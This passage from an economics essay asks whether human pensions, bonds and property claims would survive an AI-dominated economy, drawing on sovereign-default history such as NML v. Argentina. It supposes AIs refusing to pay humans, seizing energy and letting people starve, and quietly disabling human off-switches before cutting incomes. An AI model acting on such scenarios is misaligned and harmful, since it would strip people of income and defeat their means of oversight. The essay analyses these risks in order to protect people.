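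The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while AIs want something from people. Trade in existing resources ends once the resources have changed hands, so in the long run the peace depends on human labor staying valuable. Salib and Goldstein think it could, even if AIs are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers so it could spend its computing power on primes.

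Some trade can benefit both sides as long as relative costs differ, but that doesn't determine how much Betty earns. Suppose Alice is an AI that can start another copy of itself on rented chips for $40 an hour. The copy does the tax return in half an hour, for $20, while the original keeps billing clients. Betty can now charge at most $20 for her hour. If chips fall to $4 an hour, she can charge at most $2. Restrepo derived this ceiling on wages from the cost of compute.

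Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs can copy themselves, but answer that every copy needs chips and electricity. If chips were so scarce that each could earn $1,000 an hour, running a copy would also cost $1,000 an hour, and Betty could again charge up to $500. This may well happen for a time, but it would last only if the AIs' demand for compute kept exceeding supply while the economy built chips as fast as it could.

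Betty must also be able to live on resources that AIs don't badly want. People don't need AI chips to survive, but they need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Land could pose the same problem. Suppose the land that feeds one worker could instead hold solar panels producing 10 kilowatts on average, and electricity sells for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The panels would earn $12 a day. If a day of Betty's work saves the AI less than that, she can't earn enough to keep the land for growing food.

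Good wages would not give people much leverage either. If a copy of the AI would do Betty's job for $20 and she charges the same, the AI loses nothing when she stops working. If she charges $5, it loses $15, but she is badly paid. The more of the gain from trade workers take as wages, the less the AI would lose if they stopped working, and the less reason it would have to honor anyone's pension.

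### Land, permits and handmade goods

People would start the transition holding many things that AIs need and did not make. Existing facilities, such as power stations and chip factories, would matter most at first. If the owners withheld one, an AI would have to do without it until it had built a replacement. If a facility adds 10 a year to output and a new one takes three years to build, the AI loses about 30 in output, plus the cost of building. That might give the owners a strong bargaining position for a few years, but it would weaken as robots got faster at building.

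Permits could stop giving humans leverage sooner. A planning office can hold up a data center only while someone is willing and able to stop unlicensed work. Once AIs run the police and the courts, the office's refusal matters only if the AIs enforce it. Even before then, a firm that cannot get a permit in one country can often build in another.

Land and good energy sites should give humans leverage for longer, since nobody can make more of them on Earth. But a landowner can extract only the difference in value between her site and the next best one, and AIs could put solar panels in deserts or at sea. She keeps her leverage only if she leases the land instead of selling it, so that she can withhold it each year. Even then, a party that refuses to pay pensions could also refuse to pay rent, unless she could physically keep it off the land.

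Some goods, such as handmade pottery and live sport, are valuable because people produce them, so no AI can supply them. But most of the buyers would probably be other people, and selling to other people gives no one leverage over AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention the speculative possibility that AIs trained on human writing will come to prefer that people do certain tasks. That preference could outlast every technical advantage people have, though later AIs might not share it. Even if AIs paid a million human musicians well, the musicians would have little reason to strike to protect pensioners' financial claims.

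### Would AIs miss human customers?

Selling to humans would not compensate AI-run firms for their goods if the customers' money came from the firms themselves. This weakens the common argument that AI-run firms will always need someone to sell to. Suppose AI-run firms pay human holders 50 a year, through dividends, interest and the taxes that fund pensions, and people spend all 50 on food, housing and medicine from AI-run firms. The firms get their 50 back, but they have given up the goods. If they stopped paying, they would lose 50 in sales and save 50 in payments, and they could use the land, energy and machines that had served people for something else.

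Individual firms could still lose. Suppose the firms that sell to people take in 50 a year from those sales, of which 5 is profit and 45 goes to inputs that someone else would buy at the same price. A refusal to pay human holders would cost these firms 5 a year, plus whatever they had sunk into supermarkets and clinics. They would want the payments to continue, preferably with other firms paying. The payers would save 50, however, so they could compensate the sellers in full and still come out 45 ahead. Where power is divided, a grocery chain and its suppliers might still lobby usefully for pensioners, especially if nobody arranged the compensation.

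In some cases, though, AIs would lose something if humans stopped buying. A sudden stop could leave shops and factories idle for a while, as in an ordinary recession, until AIs found other uses for them. Human buyers also help cover the fixed cost of designing products that AIs use too. And AIs would lose real trade with people who pay with something of their own, such as the rent from land they control, rather than with money the AI-run economy has just given them.

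### Leverage during the transition

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people will enter the age of advanced AI with a lot of leverage. He expects the early AI economy to consist of thousands of fast-growing firms that mix human and AI workers, with no single superintelligence deciding whether to break with humanity. People will own the compute and the capital, still do physical work that the first advanced AIs find hard, and have the money to buy what AIs produce. AI-run companies could in theory build their own civilization in a desert, but leasing car factories and signing power contracts with people would be much quicker. An AI that stopped trading with people would therefore fall behind the AIs that kept trading under human law.

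Patel's condition is that human law must not be too burdensome. If a country makes AI too hard to deploy, the growth may happen elsewhere, and the country will lose its influence within decades. He also accepts that AIs will eventually outcompete people entirely. He wants to use the early years to bring AIs into the existing legal and economic system, so that by the time they do, staying is in their own interest.

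He is probably right about the early years. A firm that needs a power contract this year cannot wait for robots that may build it a power station in five years. But people would probably struggle to turn this leverage into a lasting income, because a deal struck while they are strong can be reopened when they are weak. Suppose human cooperation is worth 20 percent of output today and its value halves every five years. In Bulow and Rogoff's kind of bargaining, the largest payment that trade could support would fall to 5 percent of output after ten years and to 0.5 percent after about 27. A promise made today to pay human holders 5 percent forever would be safe for at most ten years, unless an AI that broke it would also lose its trade with other AIs. Human holders would be safer if they used their early leverage to get assets that need no later cooperation from AIs, such as farmland and power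 stations that people run and can defend.

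## Collateral and physical control

A deal that people make while they are strong would be more secure if they also held something they could take or destroy when the other side broke the deal. Lenders call this collateral, meaning property that a borrower pledges and the lender may take if the borrower does not pay.

Collateral can repay a lender if he can sell it for about as much as the borrower owes. It can also give the borrower a reason to pay, and for that it only has to be valuable to the borrower. Parisi (2017) calls a pledge a hostage if the giver values it but it is worth little or nothing to the taker. Suppose a borrower owes 100 and has pledged a machine worth 80 to anyone. If he defaults, he gains 20 and the lender recovers 80. If he has instead pledged family letters that he would pay 120 to keep, he repays the loan in full, even though the lender could not sell the letters.

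Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, shows why someone might willingly hand over a hostage. In an example that fits his model, a supplier must spend 15 on special tools before knowing whether a buyer will want the product, and then 20 to make it. The product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge 50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer forfeits 15 by canceling, the supplier can break even at 35. The buyer then takes the product whenever it is worth more than the 20 it costs to make, and is on average 4.5 better off than with free cancellation.

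But a supplier who holds the buyer's 15 might contrive a breach to keep it. Williamson therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage to send the ugly one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. By the same logic, the best hostage for human claimholders would be something that an AI would badly miss and that people could not profit from keeping. An AI would hand over a hostage only while it still wanted something in return, as Williamson's buyer wants a lower price, so people would have to get their hostages early.

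### What creditors can take from a state

States have often pledged collateral. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund (2025), in *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution*, describe nineteenth-century loans backed by valuable assets or expected export revenue. But Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, point out that a government keeps few assets abroad and cannot credibly promise to hand over those within its borders after a default.

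The law protects many of the assets that a state keeps abroad. Under the old doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody could sue a state in a foreign court without its consent. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 ended that protection for commercial activities, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that issuing bonds is a commercial activity. Creditors can therefore win judgments fairly easily, but they still struggle to collect. American courts let them seize only property in the United States that the state uses for commercial purposes. Central bank reserves are usually immune, and some governments have moved theirs to the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland for extra protection.

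One kind of collateral avoided these problems. From 1989, several governments replaced defaulted bank loans with Brady bonds, which had US Treasury bonds as collateral for the principal. Holders could count on getting the principal whether or not the debtor paid. For the same protection, human holders would need a guarantee from someone the deciding party did not control.

### NML Capital v. Argentina

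The best-known attempt to collect from a state began in 2001, when Argentina defaulted on bonds it had issued under New York law. In 2005 and 2010 it offered to exchange them for new bonds on worse terms, and most holders accepted. NML Capital, a subsidiary of the hedge fund Elliott Management, held more than $600 million in principal of the old bonds and refused. Argentina kept paying the holders of the new bonds and passed a law against paying the holdouts.

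NML looked for property to seize. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) lists some of the property that creditors of defaulting states have pursued, including presidential airplanes and, in Argentina's case, dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe. Courts eventually rejected most of these attempts.

On October 2, 2012, Ghana seized an Argentine naval sailing ship under a court order that NML had obtained (Cuadros and Levin, *ARA Libertad Sets Sail*). Argentina took Ghana to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which unanimously ordered the ship's release in December. According to Credit Slips' *Shipping News of the World* (2012), the tribunal strongly reaffirmed that warships are immune but largely avoided the central question of whether Argentina had waived that immunity. Selling the ship could never have covered a debt of this size. Holding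 it also gave NML too little leverage, since Argentina preferred ten weeks of litigation and embarrassment to paying.

NML had more success with a clause in the old bonds, in which Argentina had promised to treat them at least equally with its other foreign debt. A New York judge, Thomas Griesa, found that Argentina had broken this promise by paying only the new bondholders. He ordered that whenever Argentina paid the new bondholders everything then due, it must also pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs all it owed them, about $1.33 billion. Argentina's lawyer told the appeals court that his client "would not voluntarily obey" the order.

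The order could work even if Argentina disobeyed it, because it also bound the companies that handled the money. Argentina sent each payment to Bank of New York Mellon, the trustee for the new bonds. The trustee passed it to the bonds' registered owners, who held them on behalf of investors. The registered owners passed it to a clearing system, which distributed it to investors' banks. Griesa's order covered everyone in this chain as far as the clearing system. Argentina objected that the order violated its immunity by forcing it to spend protected resources. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013) because the order seized no property and left Argentina free to pay with any money it chose.

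In June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A month later, Argentina defaulted on the new bonds, which it had wanted to pay. It settled with the holdouts only in 2016, under newly elected president Mauricio Macri. The Second Circuit's *Attestor Value v. Republic of Argentina* (2019) records the terms. Argentina offered bondholders without an injunction their original principal plus 50 percent, and those with one their full claim, including accumulated interest, less about 30 percent. On a bond with a principal of 100 and a total claim of 300, that meant 150 without an injunction and 210 with one. The holdouts together received more than $10 billion.

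### What lawsuits cost debtors

Schumacher and colleagues searched court records for other cases and found 158 lawsuits against 34 defaulting states between 1976 and 2010, nearly all in American or British courts. Creditors sued in about 5 percent of debt restructurings, the deals by which a state reduces or postpones what it owes, in the 1980s and in 30 to 50 percent after 2000. Courts threw out only 14 of the 158 claims, and 85 ended in a settlement.

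A debtor government may lose more from being unable to borrow abroad than from settling. Governments in the sample sold bonds abroad in 14 percent of ordinary years, but in only 2 of the 140 years (1.4 percent) when creditors were trying to seize their assets. Between 2000 and 2010, no government sold a bond abroad in a year when it faced one of these lawsuits. New lenders stay away because the plaintiffs may intercept the money they lend or the repayments they are due. Governments that face lawsuits might also be worse risks, and Schumacher and colleagues admit that causes are hard to establish. But firms from the same countries could still borrow abroad, which suggests that foreign lenders were avoiding the lawsuits more than the countries.

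Lawsuits don't seem to have done much for creditors as a group. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues report that creditors' losses show no trend over more than 300 restructurings since 1800, despite changes in the law. Claims in court averaged only about 3 percent of restructured debt in the 2000s, so lawsuits could help individual creditors without much effect on overall losses. A small claim can block a large flow of money. In 2000, Elliott stopped an interest payment Peru was about to make on its Brady bonds, and Peru quickly paid Elliott about $58 million to avoid defaulting on all of them. In the Republic of Congo, creditors with less than $500 million of debt blocked the country's oil exports for years.

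### Would human holders have a New York?

NML won because it had a court that Argentina did not control and a bank that would obey the court. It also helped that Argentina wanted to pay other creditors through that bank. Human holders would have none of these advantages against a single AI that ran the courts and the payment systems.

Human creditors might have some control if power stayed divided among several AIs or states. An AI that refused to pay people in one country might still sell its products in another, where judges could order local banks to freeze its money. That would favor claims under foreign law. Greece, for example, has been repaying in full €6.4 billion to holdouts with foreign-law bonds. But our retiree's government bond and pension fall under her own country's courts.

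A foreign court would also be effective only if banks feared it more than they feared the deciding party. Argentina could not easily route its payments around New York, because its bonds tied it to a trustee there. AIs that traded mostly with one another could write contracts that avoided any place where people might win an injunction. If they kept using human banks to serve a few human customers, a court could cut them off only from those customers.

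Even with a friendly court, most people would have trouble doing what NML did. Argentina could pay off the holdouts because most of its creditors had already accepted less. A party that owed human holders 5 percent of output could afford to settle with a few who had good lawyers, but settling with everyone would mean giving up everything it had hoped to gain. The wait would also be a problem, since Argentina settled fifteen years after it defaulted. A retiree whose payments stopped when she was 70 would have been 85 by then.

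### The obsolescing bargain

Many foreign owners of mines and oil wells lost their property even though it was physical, so people who own data centers and factories may not be safer than people who own bonds. The economist Raymond Vernon explained these losses in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) through what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host government needs its money and skill and offers good terms. Afterward the company cannot move the mine, and the government can demand better terms for itself.

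Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and earns 15 a year after running costs. A company that wants a 10 percent return will build only if it expects to keep at least 10 a year, which leaves up to 5 for the government. Once the mine exists, the company could sell the equipment for only 10, which would earn 1 a year elsewhere at the same return, so it does better to stay if it keeps more than 1 a year. The government can now take almost 14.

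Many governments went further and took the whole business, especially in the 1960s and 1970s. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted acts of expropriation, each of which could cover several firms. They peaked at around 80 in 1975, fell below 20 a year by the end of the decade, and had almost stopped by the late 1980s.

Kobrin argued that expropriation declined because governments had learned to get what they wanted by taxing and regulating foreign firms, without owning them. They had also already taken many of the most tempting mines and oil fields. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, banks lent much less to developing countries, and governments that wanted foreign investment had to treat investors better. Expropriation returned in some countries, notably Venezuela and Bolivia, when oil and gas prices rose in the 2000s.

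These explanations give human owners little reassurance. A deciding party that could take most of a data center's earnings through fees or taxes might let the owners keep their title but leave them little to live on. The need for new investment would protect owners only while AI-run firms could not finance themselves.

Human owners would also lack the leverage that foreign companies had from being hard to replace. A government that seized an oil field had to find engineers to run it and customers to buy the oil, and companies that kept supplying new technology were harder to replace. An AI that took over a data center would already be running it. Chips need replacing every few years, so human owners would keep some leverage if people still controlled the supply of new ones. If AI-run factories made the chips, the human owners would have contributed only a building and a power connection,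 which they couldn't take away.

### Capital that people could switch off

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing the output of an AI-driven economy by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces it. A basic income gives them very little, since they receive cash and can only vote for the politicians who send it. Giving them shares adds a shareholder's vote, though it is unclear how much that vote would still be worth. Under the option that gives the most control, each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a device that can quickly redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

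Trammell and Ho recount an argument that democracy and the welfare state spread partly because industry brought workers together in cities and made it useful to teach them to read, which helped them organize and strike. If robots did all the work, a strike would not disrupt production, but people could still stop production by switching off machines. Trammell and Ho offer this as an illustration of how far control could go, and they concede that it might sound "cartoonish" and that putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure could be immensely risky. They also suspect that the underlying worry is too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor the market values little.

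A switch would let the retiree threaten to shut down her equipment, but she would live on the income from it. Suppose it brings her $40,000 a year. If the deciding party stopped paying her altogether, she would lose nothing more by destroying the equipment. If the party instead cut her income to $10,000 a year, destroying the equipment would cost her that remaining income and gain her nothing, so the party could reasonably expect her not to do it. Switching it off for six months would cost her only $5,000 and might win back $30,000 a year. A reversible shutdown is therefore a more believable threat than destruction, provided that she can feed herself for six months and the deciding party cannot simply wait out the shutdown.

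In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes a threat that failed. During England's twelfth-century civil war, John Marshal promised to surrender Newbury Castle to King Stephen if no help came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had nothing to gain by then from killing William, and let him live. An AI that could build data centers quickly might likewise dismiss human threats against its existing ones.

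A device that shut the equipment down whenever a payment failed to arrive would not depend on anyone being willing to order the shutdown. But a bank error would also trigger it, and a hacker who faked missed payments could shut down a large part of the economy.

The deciding party would have a strong reason to disable the switches before it cut anyone's income. If AIs maintained the equipment and wrote its software, people might not find out that their switches had stopped working until they tried to use them. People would also have to act together, which would be no easier than in a trade boycott. A government could organize the shutdown, but that would not help if the government was the one refusing to pay.

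### How growth shrinks fixed collateral

Even a perfect switch loses force as the economy grows around it. If the capital stock grows by 30 percent a year, it will be 1.3^10, or about 13.8, times as large after ten years. Today's stock will then be at most 1/13.8 of the total, or about 7 percent, even if none of it wears out. The loss is much slower at the growth rates people are used to:

| Yearly growth of the capital stock | Today's stock as a share of the total after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
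|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 86 percent | 74 percent | 55 percent |
| 10 percent | 62 percent | 39 percent | 15 percent |
| 30 percent | 27 percent | 7 percent | 0.5 percent |

Suppose people can permanently shut down 20 percent of today's capital, and their claims pay 5 percent of output each year. Assume also that losing a share of the capital stock permanently lowers output by the same share. If the deciding party refused to pay today, it would lose 20 percent of output to save 5 percent, so it pays. But if the capital stock grows 30 percent a year, the part that people can shut down falls below 5 percent of the total after a little over five years, and from then on the party would save more by refusing than it would lose. If it could invest what it saved and grow faster, it would refuse sooner.

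Physical control would protect fixed claims for longer than growing ones. If the retiree's equipment kept producing the same amount, it could keep securing the fixed $4,000 from her bond, however large the rest of the economy became. But the output of old chips may soon be worth less than the electricity they use, and then an AI would lose little if she switched them off.

To hold their share at 20 percent, people would need switches on a fifth of everything that AI-run firms added to the capital stock. The deciding party would have to agree to this every year, and it would have reason to do so only while the existing switches could still hurt it. If people allowed new construction without switches for five or six years, they would probably have too little leverage left to demand them.

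## Financial spillovers: would refusing humans damage the AIs' own balance sheets?

Unlike a boycott or an off switch, a default can hurt the debtor even if its creditors do nothing, because the debtor's own banks and firms often hold the same bonds. Russian banks owned a lot of government debt when Russia defaulted in 1998, and their losses helped set off a collapse of the financial sector. If AI-run firms owned the same bonds and shares as humans, a refusal to pay might hurt those firms too.

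A bank can sell a government bond when it needs cash, or pledge it to another bank as collateral for a short-term loan. If the government defaults, the bank loses some of its wealth and has less collateral to borrow against. It then has to cut lending, so firms invest less.

### How a default reaches domestic firms

*Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions* (Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi, 2014) models a country of savers and bankers. Bankers invest more productively than savers, but savers lend them only as much as a court could recover. The banks buy government bonds to have money when good investments come along. A default lets the country keep money it owes foreign bondholders, but it also moves wealth from the banks to taxpayers, who invest it less productively. The government cares about all its residents and weighs the gain against the loss.

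Let A be what a bank produces with each unit it invests, and α the share of this that its lenders could recover in court. If the interest rate is zero, a bank with wealth W can invest

W / (1 − αA).

Suppose A is 1.2 and α is 0.5. Each unit of bank wealth then supports 2.5 units of investment, which yield a surplus of 0.5. A default that keeps 10 from foreigners but costs the banks 30, after the taxes they save, would destroy a surplus of 15. That loss exceeds the 10 gained, so the government pays. If α were only 0.25, the lost surplus would be about 8.6, and the government would default. Stronger courts (a higher α) let banks borrow more against their own wealth, so a default that reduces that wealth destroys more surplus.

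The government in this model defaults if it can fully compensate its banks, or if the financial system can still channel all domestic savings into productive investments after the banks take losses. Gennaioli and colleagues doubt that any real financial system can do this. AIs might come closer, since an AI lender could perhaps inspect a damaged firm's books in minutes and refinance it the same day.

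Gennaioli and colleagues studied 46 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found that private credit fell by about 2.5 percent of GDP after a government default, and by more where banks held more government bonds. Where banks held few bonds and creditors had weak rights, credit may have risen. The researchers don't claim to have established cause and effect. In their wider list of 110 defaults, 74 were accompanied by a banking crisis, but in 30 of those the crisis started first.

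### What court rulings did to Argentine firms

Governments usually default when their economies are already in trouble, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the default itself does. *The Costs of Sovereign Default: Evidence from Argentina* (Hébert and Schreger, 2016) addresses this problem by using 15 rulings in NML's lawsuit against Argentina to estimate how default affected Argentine firms' share prices. A ruling for NML made default more likely, but the judges were not reacting to news about those firms.

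They calculated the probability of default from the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure bondholders against default. They then compared how this probability and share prices moved together in the two days around each ruling and at other times. For one ruling, they could track the market within the hour. The Supreme Court turned Argentina down on the morning of June 16, 2014, and between 9:30 and 10:30 the probability of default rose by about 10 percentage points while an index of Argentine shares fell 6 percent.

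Across all the rulings, a 10-point rise in the probability of default lowered the value of Argentine firms with shares traded in New York by about 6 percent. The probability rose from roughly 40 percent to 100 percent between January 2011 and the default in July 2014, which implies a total loss of about 30 percent. Hébert and Schreger estimate that Argentina's listed firms lost more than twice what the government eventually paid the holdouts. These figures depend on the assumption that the rulings affected firms only by making default more likely.

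It is less clear that the harm came through banks. Bank shares lost about 39 percent and those of non-financial firms about 30 percent, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Banks also borrow more than other firms, which magnifies any loss to their shareholders, and after an adjustment for this they did better than other firms. One possible reason is that Argentina kept paying locally owned debt issued under local law. Foreign-owned firms and exporters did worse than expected.

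This is some comfort for human holders, because it suggests a default can be costly even if it spares local creditors. But Argentina's government let the default happen anyway, and shareholders bore much of the cost. A fall in the value of AI-run firms would restrain whoever decided whether to default only if they owned those firms or needed their owners' support.

### Selling before the refusal

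Foreign holders who expect a default can try to sell. Broner, Martin and Ventura (2010), in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, show that selling could protect them completely, even if they had no way to punish the debtor.

Suppose a government bond is due to pay 100 tomorrow, and the government will pay only its own residents. A foreigner who holds the bond would rather sell it for 10 than get nothing. A resident who buys at 10 makes 90, so other residents offer 20, then 50, until the price is close to 100. Residents as a group would do better if nobody bought, because the money they spend on the bonds goes abroad, but each of them gains by buying. By the time the government decides whether to pay, residents hold all the bonds, and refusing would only move money from some residents to others.

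The buyers must expect the government to pay them. If they expect it to pay nobody, they won't buy, and the foreigners get nothing. Broner and colleagues rule this out by assuming the government has at least a slight preference for enforcing debts.

Human holders could try the same thing by selling to AIs. This would work only if the buyers competed, the deciding party could not block the sales, and that party paid the new owners regardless of who had owned the bonds before.

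**Competing buyers.** A single AI that controlled all the money would offer nothing, since every unit it paid for the bonds would be a gift to the sellers. A large buyer with smaller rivals would have to offer something. In Broner and colleagues' model, when the small buyers cannot afford all the bonds at face value, the price as a share of face value is

√(small buyers' money / face value of the bonds).

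If bonds worth 100 are for sale and the small buyers have 25 between them, the price is 50 cents on the dollar. If the buyers have only 1, it is 10 cents. Human holders could not improve the price by selling as a group, because it depends on how well the buyers coordinate. Many independent AIs with their own money would be good buyers, but a coalition of AIs that agreed not to bid would be as bad as a single AI.

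If nobody can block bond sales, a government that can commit itself before trading starts gains nothing by announcing that it will pay only residents, because foreigners would then sell to residents. It might instead announce that it will pay nobody, which would make the bonds worthless. But if residents also rely on the bonds in their dealings with one another, refusing everyone may do too much damage. Long-dated bonds offer some further protection, because foreigners can sell them before the government decides whether to pay.

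A government can also close the market or forbid payments abroad. In one of Broner and colleagues' examples, the government cannot tell payments for bonds from payments for imports, so it must stop both or neither. It stops both only if the debt is large and the gains from trade are small. AIs that ran the exchanges could probably freeze human accounts without stopping trade among themselves. They would lose their trade with people, but that might be worth little by then.

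**Resale protects foreigners in the model only because past ownership doesn't matter.** The government can tell foreigners from residents, but it considers only who holds a bond when payment is due, so foreigners can protect themselves by selling to residents. Whoever decides whether to pay humans could, with good records, instead cancel every bond that a human had owned on some earlier date, regardless of who owned it now. AIs that expected this would not buy the bonds from humans.

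The records may well be good enough to identify human owners. A depository may list only a bank or broker as the owner, but that firm knows its customers. People could conceal their ownership by holding bonds through a company or an AI. Whoever decides on payment might then demand to know who ultimately received the money, and a person who used an AI would also have to trust it to hand the money over. Resale would not protect our retiree's pension, since the state pays it to her by name and she cannot sell it.

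### Where the money would go

A foreigner who sells an Argentine bond can take the money home to a country where Argentina does not control the banks or the courts. If the retiree sold her government bond for $100,000, she would probably get a balance at an AI-run bank, which is another promise by the AI-run economy that the deciding party could also refuse to honor. Buying shares with the money would not solve the problem.

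To get out altogether, she would have to buy things she could use and keep, such as a house, tools or farmland. One person could do this easily, but a whole population could not do it quickly. In the earlier example, human claims were worth a full year's output, so turning them all into goods within a year would take everything the economy produced. Similarly, in Broner and colleagues' model, bonds keep their full price only if buyers can afford all the bonds on sale. Selling over several decades would be easier, but the deciding party would have to keep paying for most of that time.

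### Five bonds out of a hundred

Suppose humans hold 5 of 100 identical bonds and AIs hold the other 95. Each bond is due to pay 1, funded by taxes on AI-run firms. Suppose also that each unit the AI bondholders lose causes 0.2 of damage by disrupting lending between AIs. If the deciding party refused to pay anyone, the AI side would keep the 5 it owed to humans. The other 95 would only move from AI bondholders to AI taxpayers, but the disruption would cost 19.

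| Who is refused | Kept from humans | Damage among AIs | Net gain to the AI side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 19 | −14 |
| Humans only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Humans, plus 10 AI-held bonds by mistake | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The AIs' own holdings protect the humans only if the deciding party cannot tell the two groups apart. It would gain from refusing the humans even if it made some mistakes, as long as it wrongly refused fewer than 25 of the AIs' 95 bonds. It could correct most of those mistakes afterward by letting AIs prove that a bond was theirs.

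If the deciding party could not tell the bonds apart, a small human share would help protect humans. With the same rate of damage, refusing everyone would be profitable only if humans held at least 17 of the 100 bonds. As AIs grew richer and bought more of the bonds, they would have less to gain from a general default. A shrinking human share would also reduce the cost of continuing to pay humans, but would not by itself make a refusal aimed only at them unprofitable.

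The damage figure could also fall if AIs that expected a refusal stopped using the bonds as collateral or agreed in advance to compensate one another. In Gennaioli and colleagues' analysis, trading makes such compensation hard to target. If a government promises to compensate only its banks, other bondholders sell to the banks first and get paid that way. Human holders could do the same, but only if they could still sell and the deciding party compensated AIs for bonds recently bought from humans.

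### Mixing human and AI claims

An index fund already mixes its investors' money. If AIs owned 95 percent of the retiree's fund, a firm that stopped paying dividends to the fund would mostly hurt AIs. But the fund or its brokers would have a list of investors, so the deciding party could let every firm pay the fund in full and order the fund to withhold the humans' share. Judge Griesa used the same method against Argentina, though he was trying to get creditors paid.

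A fund could try to keep its list of owners secret, even from its own managers. But AIs might still withdraw their money before a refusal, and everyone would then know that the remaining owners were human. A rule against withdrawals would prevent this, but AIs would want something in return for accepting it, such as a lower price for their stake. They would also have to believe that the party deciding whether to refuse human claims would respect the rule when it mattered.

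Collateral could tie the claims together more closely. Suppose the retiree lends her bond to one AI, which pledges it to a second AI for a loan. If the deciding party cancels the bond, the second AI loses its security and has reason to object. But the deciding party could instead leave the bond in force and cancel the first AI's duty to return it. The retiree would then lose her bond without either AI having reason to object.

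She would do better to borrow against the bond herself. Suppose it is worth $100,000, and an AI lends her $80,000 and can take only the bond if she does not repay. If the deciding party then cancels the bond, the lender loses up to $80,000 and she loses only the other $20,000. The deciding party could still pay the lender and keep the rest, but she would already have most of the money. Like a seller, she would have trouble finding a safe place to put it, and a lender that expected a refusal would offer her much less.

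People might also owe money to AI-run banks, and a retiree with no income would stop paying her mortgage. Her bank would lose money, just as shops would lose her business, but it could take the house, and AIs as a group would still save more than they lost.

Mixing human and AI financial claims is likely to protect people best while it is a by-product of ordinary business that AIs would find expensive to give up. AIs could more easily recognize and avoid a pool that people had designed to protect themselves. The retiree's shares have the best chance of being protected this way, her bond has some chance, and her pension has almost none.

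### Which costs have mattered most for states

In a 2009 survey of the research, Panizza and colleagues found only limited support for the theories that states repay to avoid sanctions or exclusion from foreign credit. They found more support for the theory that states repay to avoid damaging their own economies. Gennaioli and colleagues' results and the fall in Argentine share prices are both consistent with this, although the Argentine study doesn't establish how much of the harm came through banks.

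Eberhardt (2021), in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, seems at first to disagree. He used data on up to 114 developing countries from 1970 to 2015 to compare how well four explanations predict default: reputation, punishment by creditors, domestic politics, and international spillovers. Reputation and spillovers had the largest effects, while the evidence for punishment and domestic politics was weaker.

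The spillovers in Eberhardt's study are crises that spread from one country to another. His four theories did not include damage to a government's own banks and firms, which Panizza and colleagues count as a domestic cost. The two conclusions are therefore compatible, and his ranking is little evidence about whether AI bondholders' losses would protect human bondholders. Predicting which countries default also differs from explaining why most of them pay. If default would badly damage every country's banks, that could deter all of them without helping anyone predict which ones will default.

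Defaulting can do political as well as financial damage at home. Eberhardt cites a count of 19 defaults between 1980 and 2003, and in 18 of them the ruling parties lost votes at the next election. That risk could restrain a state that relied on AIs but still held real elections, though it would not restrain an AI that did not answer to voters.

The international spillovers in Eberhardt's comparison would endanger human holders. A government may default because a crisis abroad leaves it little choice, or because it sees other governments defaulting on the same lenders and expects to negotiate better terms. If several AIs or AI-run states owed money to the same people, one refusal to pay could likewise encourage others. People who had just lost part of their income would be less able to resist the next cut.

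## Whether AIs would fear being next

A party that refused to honor claims held by humans but kept paying AIs could still be worse off if the refusal made other AIs less willing to deal with it. In 1998 the economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe made a similar argument about governments, in answer to Bulow and Rogoff. A government with savings can do without lenders, but it may still need foreign companies, suppliers and allies to trust it. If it would lose their trust by defaulting, it may have reason to repay even a very large debt.

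Suppose a government owes 100 and has saved enough never to need another loan. It also gains 8 a year from foreign companies that stay only as long as they trust it. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those gains are worth 160 today. If the government cares only about money, it will repay the debt if the companies would leave after a default, and default if they would stay.

Whether they leave depends on what they infer from the default. Tomz and Wright describe models of this kind, in which outsiders judge a government's type by its conduct, and bad conduct in one area can damage all its international relations. Sandleris shows in a similar model that if investors learn nothing from repayment, the government is always better off defaulting.

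Suppose investors think there is a 20 percent chance that a government is the kind that would cheat anyone, and that this kind would default 90 percent of the time. If a more reliable kind would default only 5 percent of the time, a default raises their estimate that the government would cheat anyone to 82 percent. If the more reliable kind would also default 90 percent of the time, perhaps because of a severe recession, the estimate stays at 20 percent.

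AIs that saw another AI refuse to pay humans would have to judge whether it might treat them the same way. If they expected nearly every AI to stop paying people who had nothing left to offer, they would learn almost nothing from the refusal about how that AI treats other AIs. If they expected most AIs to pay, the refusal would alarm them. Either expectation could be self-fulfilling, because AIs would tend to pay humans only when refusing would harm their reputations.

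### One reputation or several

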